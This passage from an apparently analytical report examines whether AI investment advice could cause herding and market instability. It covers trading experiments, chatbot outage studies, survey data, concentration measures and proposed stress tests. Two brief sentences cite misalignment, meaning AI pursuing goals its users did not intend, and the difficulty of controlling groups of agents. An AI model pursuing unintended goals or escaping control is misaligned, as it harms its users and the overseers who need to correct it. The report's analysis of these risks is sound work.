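In all of the 9% of cases, the models traded against the crowd, so these were not herding either. Their written reasoning suggests why. In one case, the price had fallen to about 15.5 after a series of sales. A model with an unfavourable hint reasoned that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, valued it at 30, and bought. It overlooked what the earlier sales implied about other traders' hints.

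When the price adjusted slowly, herding would have been the best choice in 37% of the models' decisions, but the models never herded.

The models did herd once Hansen and Lee told them in the prompt when herding was the best choice. In the slow-price version, they then followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would therefore have good reason to tune its models this way. The paper's abstract describes this as guiding the models to maximise profit, but models told only to act as a profit-maximising professional trader, or as an automated adviser, behaved much as before.

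Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make investors' reactions more varied and bubbles less common. Their results support the narrower claim that models are less inclined than people to follow a crowd. But the experiment gave every trader a separate hint, which created variety that a shared adviser might remove. In the slow-price version, three of the four models followed their hint every time. If all the traders had received the same hint, those models would presumably have all made the same trade every time. People would presumably have been more divided, because they followed their hints only about half the time.

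In one variation, Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then bought on bad news and sold on good in every decision. Investors who rely on the same model could share a mistake like this. The newest of the four models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was unaffected, so this fault may be disappearing.

### A run on an imaginary fund

Withdrawals from a fund are a harder test of coordination, because each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the full paper behind their ECB article, imagine a fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can leave early. Anyone who leaves receives 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out each 1, so every departure hurts those who stay. If *W* investors leave, each one who stays receives

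2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the health of the fund's investments.

When θ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody leaves, exactly 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if 29 others leave. The best choice is therefore to do what most others do. Economists call this strategic complementarity, meaning that one person's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others. Leaving is best whatever others do when θ is below 0.5, and staying is best whatever others do when θ is above about 0.77.

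Anand and colleagues gave this decision to two kinds of AI. The simpler one, Q-learning, started with no knowledge and learned by trial and error over 500,000 rounds. The other was a language model, DeepSeek's R1, and they gave 30 separate copies identical instructions.

The Q-learning investors always moved together, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was higher. The researchers then added a risk that the fund would fail and pay nothing to those who stayed, while keeping the average return the same. The Q-learning investors now left healthy funds too, at values of θ up to about 0.85. They learned from each failure that staying was dangerous, and once they were leaving, they had few chances to learn otherwise.

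This change did not affect the choices of the language model's copies, which was correct because the average return was the same. The copies also agreed whenever one choice was clearly best. In the middle range, where either choice could be right, their choices differed. Some copies predicted that others would stay, some treated others as equally likely to stay or go, and some planned for the worst case. The researchers had set the model to be as consistent as possible, but tiny numerical differences between runs still led to different reasoning.

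Identical copies of one model gave different answers to the same question, which counts against the simplest version of the worry about shared models. But they differed only when the facts pointed to no single answer. When the fund was plainly weak, all 30 copies left it. Leaving was the right decision for each of them, but it would still have forced a real fund manager to sell assets in a hurry.

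In another version, each copy saw a slightly different estimate of θ. The copies all reasoned the same way, working out a cut-off and leaving if their estimate fell below it. In one run with θ at 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 left, only because their estimates differed.

The paper tested one language model in one game, and small changes to the prompt affected the results. When the researchers removed all mention of funds and investing, fewer copies of the model left. They suggest that a financial setting may make the model more cautious. If so, the advice given to many clients could share that caution.

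### Why a run could be sudden

Much of the theory in this area comes from Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) included misinformation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its users did not intend) among the ways AI could undermine financial stability. They later showed, in a model summarised by Anand and colleagues, that AI can make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt because it processes information better, relies on common data and acts faster.

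Suppose each investor in the imaginary fund estimates θ with an error of up to η in either direction. In theory, some investors leave and others stay only when θ is within η of a critical value. Below that range everyone leaves, and above it everyone stays. If η is 0.05, a fall of 0.01 in θ within the range makes another 10% of the active investors leave. If better information reduces η to 0.01, the same fall makes another 50% leave. Better information doesn't change the critical value, so in this model it makes a run more sudden but not more likely.

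Danielsson (2025), in a set of lecture slides titled *AI and financial stability*, suggests that AI could also compress a crisis from days or weeks into minutes or hours. None of the experiments described so far tests this prediction, because they proceed in rounds and everyone waits for the slowest trader.

Danielsson also argues that people vary more than AI systems and so are steadier as a group. The experiments support this only in part. Hansen and Lee's models used their hints more uniformly than the professionals did, but copies of DeepSeek disagreed with each other exactly where a run could have gone either way.

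His point about data is harder to answer. Crises are so rare (one every 43 years, by his count) that models have the least data on the conditions in which their advice matters most. Models that agree in ordinary conditions may disagree in a panic, and vice versa.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each experiment gave its traders and what it counted as acting alike.

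| Experiment | What each AI trader saw | What counted as acting alike |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, 64 scenarios | The same market data | Trades that moved together for reasons other than mispricing |
| Ross and colleagues, simulated market | The same commentary | No direct measure; they tracked how far the price strayed from the true value |
| Hansen and Lee | A private hint and the earlier trades | Ignoring the hint to follow others |
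| Anand and colleagues | The same facts, or slightly different estimates | Leaving the fund together |

The information traders had best explains how alike they acted. Traders with separate hints followed them and so acted differently, while traders with the same data acted more alike, and those who read the same false commentary made the same mistake. People who ask a chatbot about the day's news are more like the traders with the same data, because although they differ in age, wealth and plans, few have private information about what a share is worth. Personal circumstances may affect how much a client should sell more than whether they should sell at all, but none of these experiments tested this with realistic client questions.

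Agreement also depends on the task, and models agree most readily when a problem has a textbook answer. In *Can Large Language Models Trade* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), one AI trader valued a share at $28 by dividing an expected dividend of $1.40 by an interest rate of 5%. Other models given the same two numbers would probably use the same formula. There was no such formula for the middle range of the fund experiment, and the answers varied.

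The third explanation is the objective the AI is given. Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market where AI traders place orders much as on an exchange. He instructed some to act as value investors, who look for cheap shares, and others to follow trends or take the opposite side from the crowd. They followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Depending on the mix of traders, the market produced sensible prices, bubbles or slow reactions to news.

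One model can therefore support different behaviour if its users give it different instructions. But a company that writes the standing instructions for a popular app sets part of the objective for every client, and changing a few sentences could shift all their advice on the same day. Lopez-Lira raises the possibility that traders built on similar models will respond alike and make markets less stable, but he does not measure it. His November 2025 slides describe a newer version of the simulator that includes borrowing, short-selling and forced sales when traders cannot meet margin calls. These features would allow a test of whether similar trades can set off a fire sale.

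The choice of models may also matter. *Machine Spirits*, a paper from April 2026, found that behavior varies widely between models. It also suggests that AI may have seemed to calm markets in earlier experiments because those experiments included too few kinds of trader.

This is compatible with Ross and colleagues' finding that trades by models from different companies are correlated, because correlation measures whether trades rise and fall together, not whether they are the same size. If bad news makes one model sell 100 shares and another sell 500, the two behave very differently, but both add to the selling.

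People often hold a view about a share without trading on it. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that AI traders' stated expectations translate more directly into trades than people's do. If so, the same amount of agreement would produce more simultaneous trading among AI agents than among people. This matters mainly when AI places the orders.

### What trading data show

ChatGPT sometimes stops working, at times its users cannot choose. If trading changes when that happens, some investors must have been relying on it.

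*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. According to its abstract, the fall was larger for companies with fresh news and for those with many short-term institutional owners. The fall did not begin until about 30 minutes after ChatGPT went down, according to Singapore Management University, the authors' university. This delay suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret news rather than to place orders.

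*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) examines small investors' trades in five-minute intervals. During chatbot outages, their trading volume fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. These figures may understate how many people use AI, since some users could have switched to another chatbot or acted on advice they already had.

However, investors can rely on a chatbot without herding. In He's data, small investors made an average of about 65 trades in each stock every five minutes, and about four of those disappeared during a ChatGPT outage. Volume would fall by the same amount whether the four missing trades were all purchases, in which case ChatGPT had been pushing the price up, or two purchases and two sales, in which case it had been adding to trading without pushing the price either way.

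Cheng and colleagues also found that prices moved less during outages and that each trade affected them less. They take this as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading. A pause in one-sided buying or selling could have similar effects. But they found that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices more informative in the long run, which fits their explanation better than it fits herding.

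Wu Fan, a professor at CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, concludes from a study of small investors that AI echoes the market's existing mood and has no independent influence on trading. This is hard to reconcile with the outage results, unless chatbots affect how much people trade more than whether they buy or sell. Echoing the market's mood could still encourage herding, because an investor who doubts the prevailing view may give up that doubt when a chatbot presents that view as analysis.

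There is even less evidence on whether chatbots recommend similar portfolios to different clients. Hansen and Lee cite two relevant papers. Lee and colleagues found in *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) that models favour large companies' shares and contrarian strategies. A shared bias towards large companies would make portfolios more alike, though their shares are also the easiest to sell quickly. Fedyk and colleagues found in *AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (2024) that AI's investment preferences reflect some demographic groups better than others, but that adding a person's characteristics to the prompt can correct this. Clients who tell a chatbot more about themselves may therefore get more varied advice.

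Baldinger's study of a US wealth platform comes closer to real portfolios. Clients who used the AI assistant moved toward index funds, so on average their holdings changed in the same direction, though such a gradual shift need not be destabilising.

Nobody appears to have traced a market crash or a run on a fund or bank to AI advice. In the closest precedent, many Chilean pension savers switched funds together on a popular adviser's recommendations, which did not depend on a foundation model. A convincing test would need records of the advice that users of several models received during a sharp market fall, and of the trades they then made. Baldinger could link advice to trades, but only on one platform.

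## Measuring how concentrated and how similar the advice is

To judge whether AI advice could move a market, an authority needs to know how many people and how much money follow it, which models produce it, how similar it is, and how much of it turns into trades without anyone's approval. Current data show fairly well how many people follow the advice but cover the rest poorly. Similarity matters most for herding, but few authorities try to measure it.

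### How many people, and how much money

The best official figures on the public's use of AI for personal finance come from the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026. It found that 16% used AI for at least one personal finance task, such as budgeting or reviewing investments. Among people who had shopped for or used an investment product in the past year, about a third had used AI to help.

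Far fewer did what the AI suggested. Of those who used it for investing, 18% said they followed its suggestion, while 78% said they compared it with other information (people could give more than one answer). The share who followed an AI's suggestion was therefore 18% of a third, or about 6%, of people who were active in investments that year. This estimate is shaky because only 630 people in the survey had used AI for any financial product, and fewer still for investments.

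Other surveys give very different numbers. The Biggish's *28 million UK adults use AI for money management* reports a Lloyds Banking Group finding that 56% of UK adults had used AI to manage money in the past year. Part of the gap arises because the FCA asked about current use. But the FCA also found that only 67% of adults use AI for any purpose, so the Lloyds figure would mean that more than four in five of them use it for money. IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI* reports a Fidelity International study which found that 23% of UK retail investors use generative AI to inform their decisions. In a US survey that Kohli cites, 62% of 938 investors used AI tools for investment decisions, but only 22% used them to help with portfolio decisions.

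Young investors may be the most likely to act on AI advice without checking it. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covers 666 people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are thinking about it. Four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing, and 38% of the whole group thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on AI output.

Almost no data exist on how much money is involved. The consultancy STRAT7 reports that 55% of UK adults use AI for financial questions, and that 40% of these users have asked for investment guidance and invested an average of £2,350 based on an answer. With about 51 million adults, that comes to £26 billion. Using the FCA's figure of 16% instead of 55% reduces the total to about £8 billion.

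An authority needs to know how much money clients would move in the same week after bad news, and neither total measures that. It could get a better estimate by surveying people about how much they have invested and how much they bought or sold the last time they followed an AI's suggestion. For now, modelers have to guess. Kohli, for example, assumes that AI agents manage 5% of the stock market and tests values from 1% to 15%.

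### What authorities collect from firms

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), produced jointly with the FCA, is the fourth survey of AI use at UK financial firms. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers account for 79% of firms' cloud and computing relationships, according to a Chinese news report on the survey (凤凰网, 2026, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*). Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire.

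The 79% figure is more useful for judging the risk of outages than of herding, since two banks can rent computers from the same company and run different models on them. In the 2024 edition of the survey, the three most popular model providers made up 44% of all the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. But this counts mentions, so a model that drafts emails has the same weight as one that helps to choose investments.

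The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) makes that comparison and is the main international guide to the data that authorities could collect. It draws on a survey that received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. It separates direct indicators, which measure a risk itself, from proxy indicators, which give only indirect evidence of it.

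Direct indicators of adoption include inventories of what firms use AI for and the share of firms that use it for each purpose. Patents, job advertisements and technology budgets are proxies. To track reliance on AI providers, authorities could count the critical services that depend on a single provider, or add up the assets of institutions whose critical operations depend on outside AI.

For "market correlations", the heading that covers herding, the board has no direct indicator to offer. A measure of how AI models interact would qualify, as would stress test results, but neither was available. It suggests three proxies instead:

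- Authorities could count the institutions that use each popular model, and record the models' features and training data. A simple count treats a small broker and a giant fund manager alike, so it would be better to weight each institution by its assets.
- Researchers could look for statistical links between AI use and price movements, as in the studies of ChatGPT outages. It is hard to establish cause this way, because firms disclose little about when and how they use AI.
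- Supervisors could ask how much autonomy AI has in important markets, which bears mainly on how fast a herd could move.

The Financial Stability Board acknowledges gaps in the data. Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none more often. Models change much faster. Anthropic released three between 22 September and 7 October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). Definitions also differ. A firm that adapts an outside company's model may report it as "third-party" or "internally developed", and the second label hides that other firms share the same model. AI providers often fall outside financial supervision. The indicators of adoption and market correlations cover institutions, so they miss savers who consult a chatbot directly.

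### Which models produce the advice

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. For September 2026, Kohli uses chatbot shares of 80.5%, 10.9%, 5.9%, 1.8% and 1.0%:

0.805² + 0.109² + 0.059² + 0.018² + 0.010² ≈ 0.66.

The result is also the chance that two users picked at random rely on the same provider. ChatGPT's share alone contributes 0.65, so the smaller shares add little to it.

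These figures come from a company that measures web traffic, and they do not count users. As Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) explains, they count clicks that lead from a chatbot to another website. A person who reads an answer and clicks on nothing leaves no trace, and a chatbot that works like a search engine gets a bigger share than its popularity would suggest. Momentic publishes estimates of visits to the chatbots' own websites, which give a very different picture of the same month, April 2026:

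| | Share of clicks to other websites (Statcounter) | Share of visits to the chatbots' websites (Momentic) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.9% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 9.0% | 27.4% |
| Perplexity | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Copilot | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek | 0.01% | 4.1% |
| Grok | Not counted | 2.8% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.61 | 0.38 |

Counts of website visits exclude the use of phone apps and of assistants built into other software. For apps, Fortune (2026) reported early-2026 shares of 45.3% for ChatGPT, 25.2% for Gemini and 15.2% for Grok, which give an index of about 0.3. The index also varies by country, so a national authority should start from national data. Momentic's figures for website visits in September 2026 give an index of 0.50 in the UK and 0.40 in Italy, where Gemini narrowly leads.

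None of these measures shows how much money people invest on each model's advice, because most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with investing and some users are much richer than others. Suppose one provider has 80% of users and another has 20%, which gives an index of 0.68. If the second provider's users each invest four times as much on its advice as the first provider's users do on theirs, the two providers guide equal amounts of money, and the index based on money is 0.5. If they each invest 16 times as much, that index is 0.68 again, but the second provider guides 80% of the money, so an authority that looked only at usage would focus on the wrong provider.

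Different brands can also run on the same model. If five wealth apps each have a fifth of the market, the index by brand is 0.20. If three of them run on one model and two on another, the index by model is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For this reason, Kohli thinks true concentration is probably higher than the chatbot shares suggest. The shares can also overstate concentration, since a single company may offer several models that do not always give the same answer.

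For wealth apps, companies' spending on access to models may be a better guide than chatbot traffic. In the December 2025 data Kohli uses, three providers received 88% of this spending, and the concentration index was about 0.28. Those data cover every industry, so to get the right figure for finance, an authority would have to ask each regulated platform which model and version it uses and how much client money follows the advice.

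### From market shares to independent advisers

The Herfindahl index doesn't measure whether different providers' models give the same advice. If they always did, a market with ten providers would behave as if it had one. Kohli therefore combines the index with two measures of similarity to get the effective number of independent advisers, which is how many fully independent advisers would produce the same variation in total demand as the real, correlated ones.

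Kohli divides the variation in advice from day to day into parts. A share *h* is due to the client's own circumstances. The rest comes from the models, and a share *c* of that rest is common to all providers. If *H* is the Herfindahl index, then for a large number of clients

effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*)(*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*)].

The formula follows from comparing two clients picked at random. Take *h* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.48. If both clients use the same provider, their advice differs only because of their circumstances, so its correlation is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If they use different providers, they share only the common part, and the correlation is 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.288. The chance that they share a provider is *H*, or 0.66. The average correlation is therefore

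0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.288 ≈ 0.494,

and the effective number is 1 / 0.494, or about 2.0. This means that total demand swings as much as it would if two unrelated advisers each served half the clients.

Adding clients barely raises the effective number of independent advisers. With an average correlation of 0.494, ten clients are equivalent to 1.8 independent advisers, and both 100 clients and a million clients are equivalent to 2.0. The cause is the same variance floor that appeared in the trading experiments.

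The choice of market-share data makes fairly little difference. With the same *c* and *h*, October's website visits (an index of 0.40) give 2.4 advisers and the data on companies' spending give 2.7. This number could not rise above 3.5 even if every provider were tiny, which limits what a cap on market shares could achieve.

The answer is much more sensitive to *h*. With *H* fixed at 0.66, the effective number is:

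| Share due to the client's circumstances (*h*) | Models share nothing (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.48 | *c* = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 12.1 | 10.8 |

Both values of *c* above zero have some evidence behind them. The 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues' trading scenarios, and the 0.78 is the correlation another study found between two leading models' readings of market sentiment. Neither study looked at advice to clients with different circumstances. The headline figure of 2.0 depends most on *h*, which has the least evidence behind it because its value is Kohli's assumption.

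### How to estimate the missing inputs

An authority could estimate both *c* and *h* by questioning the models. It would write several hundred client profiles that match the real population in age, wealth, plans and existing investments. After each of a series of real or invented news events, it would ask every model the same question about every profile, such as what percentage of the client's savings should be in shares. Five models, 500 profiles and 100 events would produce 250,000 answers.

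The measure should be the change in each answer since the previous event. A model may always recommend more shares to a 30-year-old than to a 70-year-old, but that constant difference causes no trades. Herding can occur when the model advises both clients to sell on the same day.

The authority would then calculate the correlation between the changes for each pair of profiles. In Kohli's framework, the average correlation is 1 − *h* between profiles on the same model and (1 − *h*)*c* between profiles on different models. If these averages were 0.60 and 0.29, *h* would be 0.40 and *c* would be 0.29 / 0.60, or about 0.48.

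The design of the test could distort the result. Averaging several answers to the same question, as Ross and colleagues did, would make advice look more alike than it is. Wording the question identically each time would do the same, because real clients phrase their questions differently. Using profiles more varied than the real clientele would make advice look less alike than it is. The test should also go through the apps that clients use, since a company's standing instructions can change a model's advice.

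Results from calm periods may be misleading in a crisis. In the experiment with an imaginary fund, copies of one model gave different answers when the facts were ambiguous, but all left when the fund was plainly weak. If severe news has the same effect on real advice, *h* will fall in a crisis. A drop from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the effective number from 2.0 to 1.5. The authority should estimate *h* separately for severe events and repeat the test whenever a major model changes.

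Actual trades would provide a check on these measures. Suppose an authority rescales 1,000 clients' daily trades so that each client's trades have an average of zero and a variance of 1, then adds them up across clients each day. The average square of the daily total would be about 1,000 if the clients acted independently and 1,000², or a million, if they all acted identically. Dividing a million by the observed average gives the effective number of independent advisers, so an average of 500,000 would mean two. Kohli shows that platforms could supply such totals without revealing any client's trades.

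This method detects change slowly. The typical error is about 9% with a year of daily data but 32% with 20 trading days, so the effect of a new model might stay hidden for months. The data also do not yet exist on a useful scale, and brokers cannot tell which customers consulted a chatbot before placing an order.

Any estimate also needs a comparison with people who do not use AI, because investors have always reacted to the same news and human advisers at one firm often follow a common house view. A figure of 2.0 would be alarming if clients of human advisers scored 50, but much less so if they scored 3. Kohli's paper gives no such benchmark.

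Even a precise effective number would not predict every kind of damage. Kohli tested possible warning signs in 240 simulated economies, using the first half of each to forecast losses from market-wide selling in the second. The Herfindahl index did not predict these losses. The similarity of views predicted them only weakly, because automatic rules caused most of the market-wide selling in the simulation. The share of wealth that AI agents managed explained about 23% of the variation in losses, and Kohli's own fragility index predicted losses better still.

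### How much happens without approval

Financial firms use AI agents widely but give them little freedom. According to 凤凰网, 80% of firms in the 2026 UK survey had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

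The FCA found that 14% of people who use AI for personal finance tasks, or about 2% of all adults surveyed, give it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. The survey question did not distinguish between AI that can only read a bank balance and AI that can move the money, and an authority would need to know the difference.

The FCA also asked people whether they would use some possible future services. For saving and investing, 34% said they would use an AI that only makes suggestions, 28% would use one that acts with their permission each time, and 20% would let it act alone within limits they had set. These answers are a weak guide to what people will do, but the drop from 28% to 20% is fairly small.

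Requiring clients to approve trades slows trading only if they take time to decide. Platforms could report how often clients approve trades, how long they take, and how much money AI agents can move without their approval.

They could also report how many clients have a risk overlay and what triggers it. Kohli had to assume that half of clients have a rule that responds to volatility and 30% have one that responds to losses. Regulated platforms already hold this information, so it may be the easiest of these measurements to obtain.

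## Stress tests for AI advice

A stress test could show how much investors would sell on AI advice in a crisis, before one happens. No authority appears to have run such a test on the advice itself. The Bank of England has come closest. It has run an exercise on how financial firms react to one another and joined a project that puts AI agents into a simulated market.

### What an ordinary stress test misses

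In a bank stress test, the supervisor describes a severe recession or market crash, and each bank works out what it would lose. If the losses would leave a bank with too little capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses), the supervisor can make it raise more. The UK authorities test the financial resilience of banks, insurers and clearing houses, according to the Bank of England's *Stress testing* page.

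Supervisors usually fix the path of prices in a stress test in advance, so nothing the banks do can change it. Suppose ten banks each hold £2 billion of the same bonds, and the scenario cuts the price by 10%. Each bank loses £200 million and plans to raise cash by selling its remaining £1.8 billion of bonds. All ten pass. The test does not detect this herding because it never adds the banks' plans together, so nobody has checked whether anyone would buy £18 billion of bonds. If no one would, the price will fall by much more than 10%.

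### How the Bank of England tested the whole system

The Bank of England (2024) added firms' plans together in its system-wide exploratory scenario and published the results that November. Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. The Bank asked them to imagine two weeks in which a geopolitical shock raised yields on UK government bonds (gilts) by 1.15 percentage points, hit corporate bonds harder and caused a mid-sized hedge fund to fail.

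In the first round, the firms worked out how the shock would affect them and said how they would respond. Banks also reported how much they would lend to clients and how many bonds they would buy from them. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of each market and looked for plans that could not all succeed. It then told the firms what it had found and made the scenario worse to reflect their combined actions. In the second round, the firms said how they would change their plans.

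Pension schemes, insurers, funds and banks all wanted to sell sterling corporate bonds within days, but banks were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their books, and about £3 billion of sell orders had no buyer. About £2 billion still had none after the Bank lowered prices in the second round. Most sellers needed cash or were following instructions they had agreed in advance, so a lower price did not stop them. Other investors might have bought, but they needed weeks or months to study the market, find the money or get permission.

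The Bank also found that firms had mistaken expectations of each other. More than half of the fund managers counted on borrowing more against their bonds. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more.

Gilts held up much better, with buyers for nearly all of the roughly £4.7 billion that investors wanted to sell. The Bank also did not find that falling corporate bond prices would set off significant further sales. The damage came from many firms selling at once rather than from a long cascade, and Kohli's simulation of AI-managed portfolios suggests the same.

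Many firms measured risk in similar ways, often using data from the last few years. As recent crises drop out of the data, these firms' risk limits could loosen together and then tighten together in the next shock. Firms that share an AI model could act alike for the same reason.

The exercise is an imperfect template for testing AI advice because it included no savers or chatbots and was slow. The Bank launched it in June 2023, used firms' positions from that October, and reported 17 months after the launch. By then hedge funds, which had been net lenders of cash against gilts, were borrowing about £50 billion. A second exercise, begun in December 2025, covers private markets, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario* page.

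### Project Logos

The BIS Innovation Hub, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank launched Project Logos in June 2026 to study AI agents that manage portfolios in an artificial market. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers control the conditions and observe how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. The aim is to learn what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. The project's poster adds the aims of examining whether the agents amplify stress and testing interventions that might change their behaviour.

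The market is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers interact. Central banks have used such models for years (Borsos, Carro and colleagues, 2025, *Agent-based modeling at central banks*), but the decision-makers usually follow fixed rules, such as "sell a tenth of your shares when volatility passes 25%". Project Logos will run both kinds of manager and compare them.

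Comparing AI managers with rule-based managers should help to identify the cause of heavy selling. If both sell heavily when they hit the same risk limit, the limit is probably the cause, and a different AI model would change little. If only the AI managers sell together, the cause is more likely to be how they read the news.

A simulation can also reveal a remedy's side effects before anyone imposes it. Borsos and colleagues cite a model by Kerbl, from Austria's central bank, in which a ban on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply) reduced volatility but made extreme losses more likely. A transaction tax led to fewer crashes but more volatility.

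The partners have published no results. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the work as still under way in late November. The results will apply most directly to AI that manages money itself, and less directly to savers who ask a chatbot for advice and then decide for themselves. Language models may be poor stand-ins for these savers. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders vary less than people, stay closer to an asset's underlying value and do not produce large bubbles, so a simulation that used them to represent the public would probably understate market instability.

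### Could agents take account of the public interest?

The same simulations could test Breeden's idea of building public policy aims into AI agents' objectives. She has not said which aims these would be or how an agent would weigh them against its client's interests.

In the simplest version, the agent would maximise

client's gain − *λ* × cost to everyone else,

where *λ* sets how much other people count. An ordinary agent has a *λ* of 0.

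It is hard to decide what to include in the cost. In the earlier example of a $200 billion market, a $1,000 sale took about $2,000 off the combined value of everyone's holdings. If the cost were defined as that loss and *λ* were 1, almost nobody would ever be allowed to sell. But most of the $2,000 is a gain to future buyers, so the cost should include only the further damage from forced sales and failing firms. That damage is close to zero in normal markets, and nobody can measure it quickly in a crisis.

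An adviser with a legal duty to a client cannot easily hold back a sale for the market's benefit. Clients would also have reason to switch to an agent without the extra objective, because those who sell first in a run lose least. And if every agent had the same instruction to hold in a crash, they would still act as a herd, all holding even when the asset really had lost its value.

Language models also have no formula that an authority could edit, and their users instruct them in words. Lopez-Lira's AI traders followed their instructions even when this lost them money, which is encouraging. But the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of them.

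A useful experiment would run the same simulated crash several times, giving the public-interest instruction to none of the agents, then a quarter, half and all of them. Researchers could then compare how far prices fell and how much clients lost when their agents did or did not have the instruction. If clients whose agents had it lost much more, firms would be unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

### A procedure for testing the advice

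An authority need not wait for a full simulation. The firms in the Bank of England's exercise had to predict their own behaviour, but an authority can question an AI product directly and get its advice in seconds. The test would have six steps:

1. Choose a shock and present it as clients would meet it, through several days of news reports, prices and commentary. Past crashes make poor scenarios because models have read how they ended. A model that knows how quickly shares recovered after March 2020 may tell everyone to hold. One version of the scenario could include false commentary, which badly misled the AI traders in Ross and colleagues' experiment.
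2. Put the scenario to the products people actually use, on behalf of several hundred client profiles. A chatbot that can search the web will discover that the crash never happened, so the provider would have to supply a copy cut off from live news. An authority may need legal powers to get one.
3. Record the recommended trades as amounts of money, including purchases. Much advice is vague, so the authority needs a rule for it before it sees any answers. It might count "consider reducing your exposure" as a sale of 5%, then check how much the result changes at 0% and 10%.
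4. Multiply each recommendation by the money that the profile represents and by the share of such clients who would follow it.
5. Subtract purchases from sales in each market, and convert the remainder into a price move.
6. Give the products the new prices and ask again, adding any sales by risk overlays, until further sales are small.

The authority should put the same scenario to a panel of human advisers, because some clients would have sold even without AI advice. Only the difference between sales under AI advice and sales under human advice is due to AI.

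### A worked case

Suppose AI advises on 5% of a $10 trillion share market, or $500 billion. After the shock, the products recommend moving 20% of clients' holdings into cash, which would mean selling $100 billion. If clients holding 30% of the advised money follow the recommendation, they sell $30 billion.

The square-root rule gives a rough estimate of the effect on prices:

price fall ≈ *σ* × √(*Q* / *V*),

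where *σ* is the market's daily volatility (the size of a typical day's move), *Q* is the amount sold and *V* is the amount that normally changes hands in a day. Selling a full day's volume therefore moves the price by about one typical day's move. With daily volatility of 1.2% and $40 billion traded each day, the fall is

1.2% × √(30 / 40) ≈ 1.0%.

The result depends on how many clients follow the advice:

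| Share of advised money that follows | Sales | Price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 0.6% |
| 18% | $18 billion | 0.8% |
| 30% | $30 billion | 1.0% |
| 60% | $60 billion | 1.5% |
| 100% (agents carry out all the advice) | $100 billion | 1.9% |

The 18% is the share of people using AI for investing who told the FCA that they followed the AI's suggestion. Under full automation, sales are more than five times as large as at 18%, but the fall is only slightly more than twice as large.

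A fall of 1.0% is smaller than this market's typical daily move, so on these numbers AI advice would not cause a crisis in a large, calm market. But the fall grows in proportion to volatility, so if the shock had already tripled volatility to 3.6%, the same $30 billion would lower prices by 3.1%. AI could also weaken the buying side. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

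If the products respond to the 1.0% fall by recommending that clients sell another 5% of their original holdings, and 30% of clients follow, sales rise by $7.5 billion to $37.5 billion and the total fall reaches about 1.2%. If the products instead recommend buying back 5%, net sales drop to $22.5 billion and the total fall shrinks to 0.9%. The direction of the second-round advice may be the most informative result of the test, because it shows whether the models would amplify a crash or dampen it.

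The tester has to add up the sales before taking the square root. Applying the rule separately to the extra $7.5 billion gives a further fall of 0.5%, about four times the correct figure.

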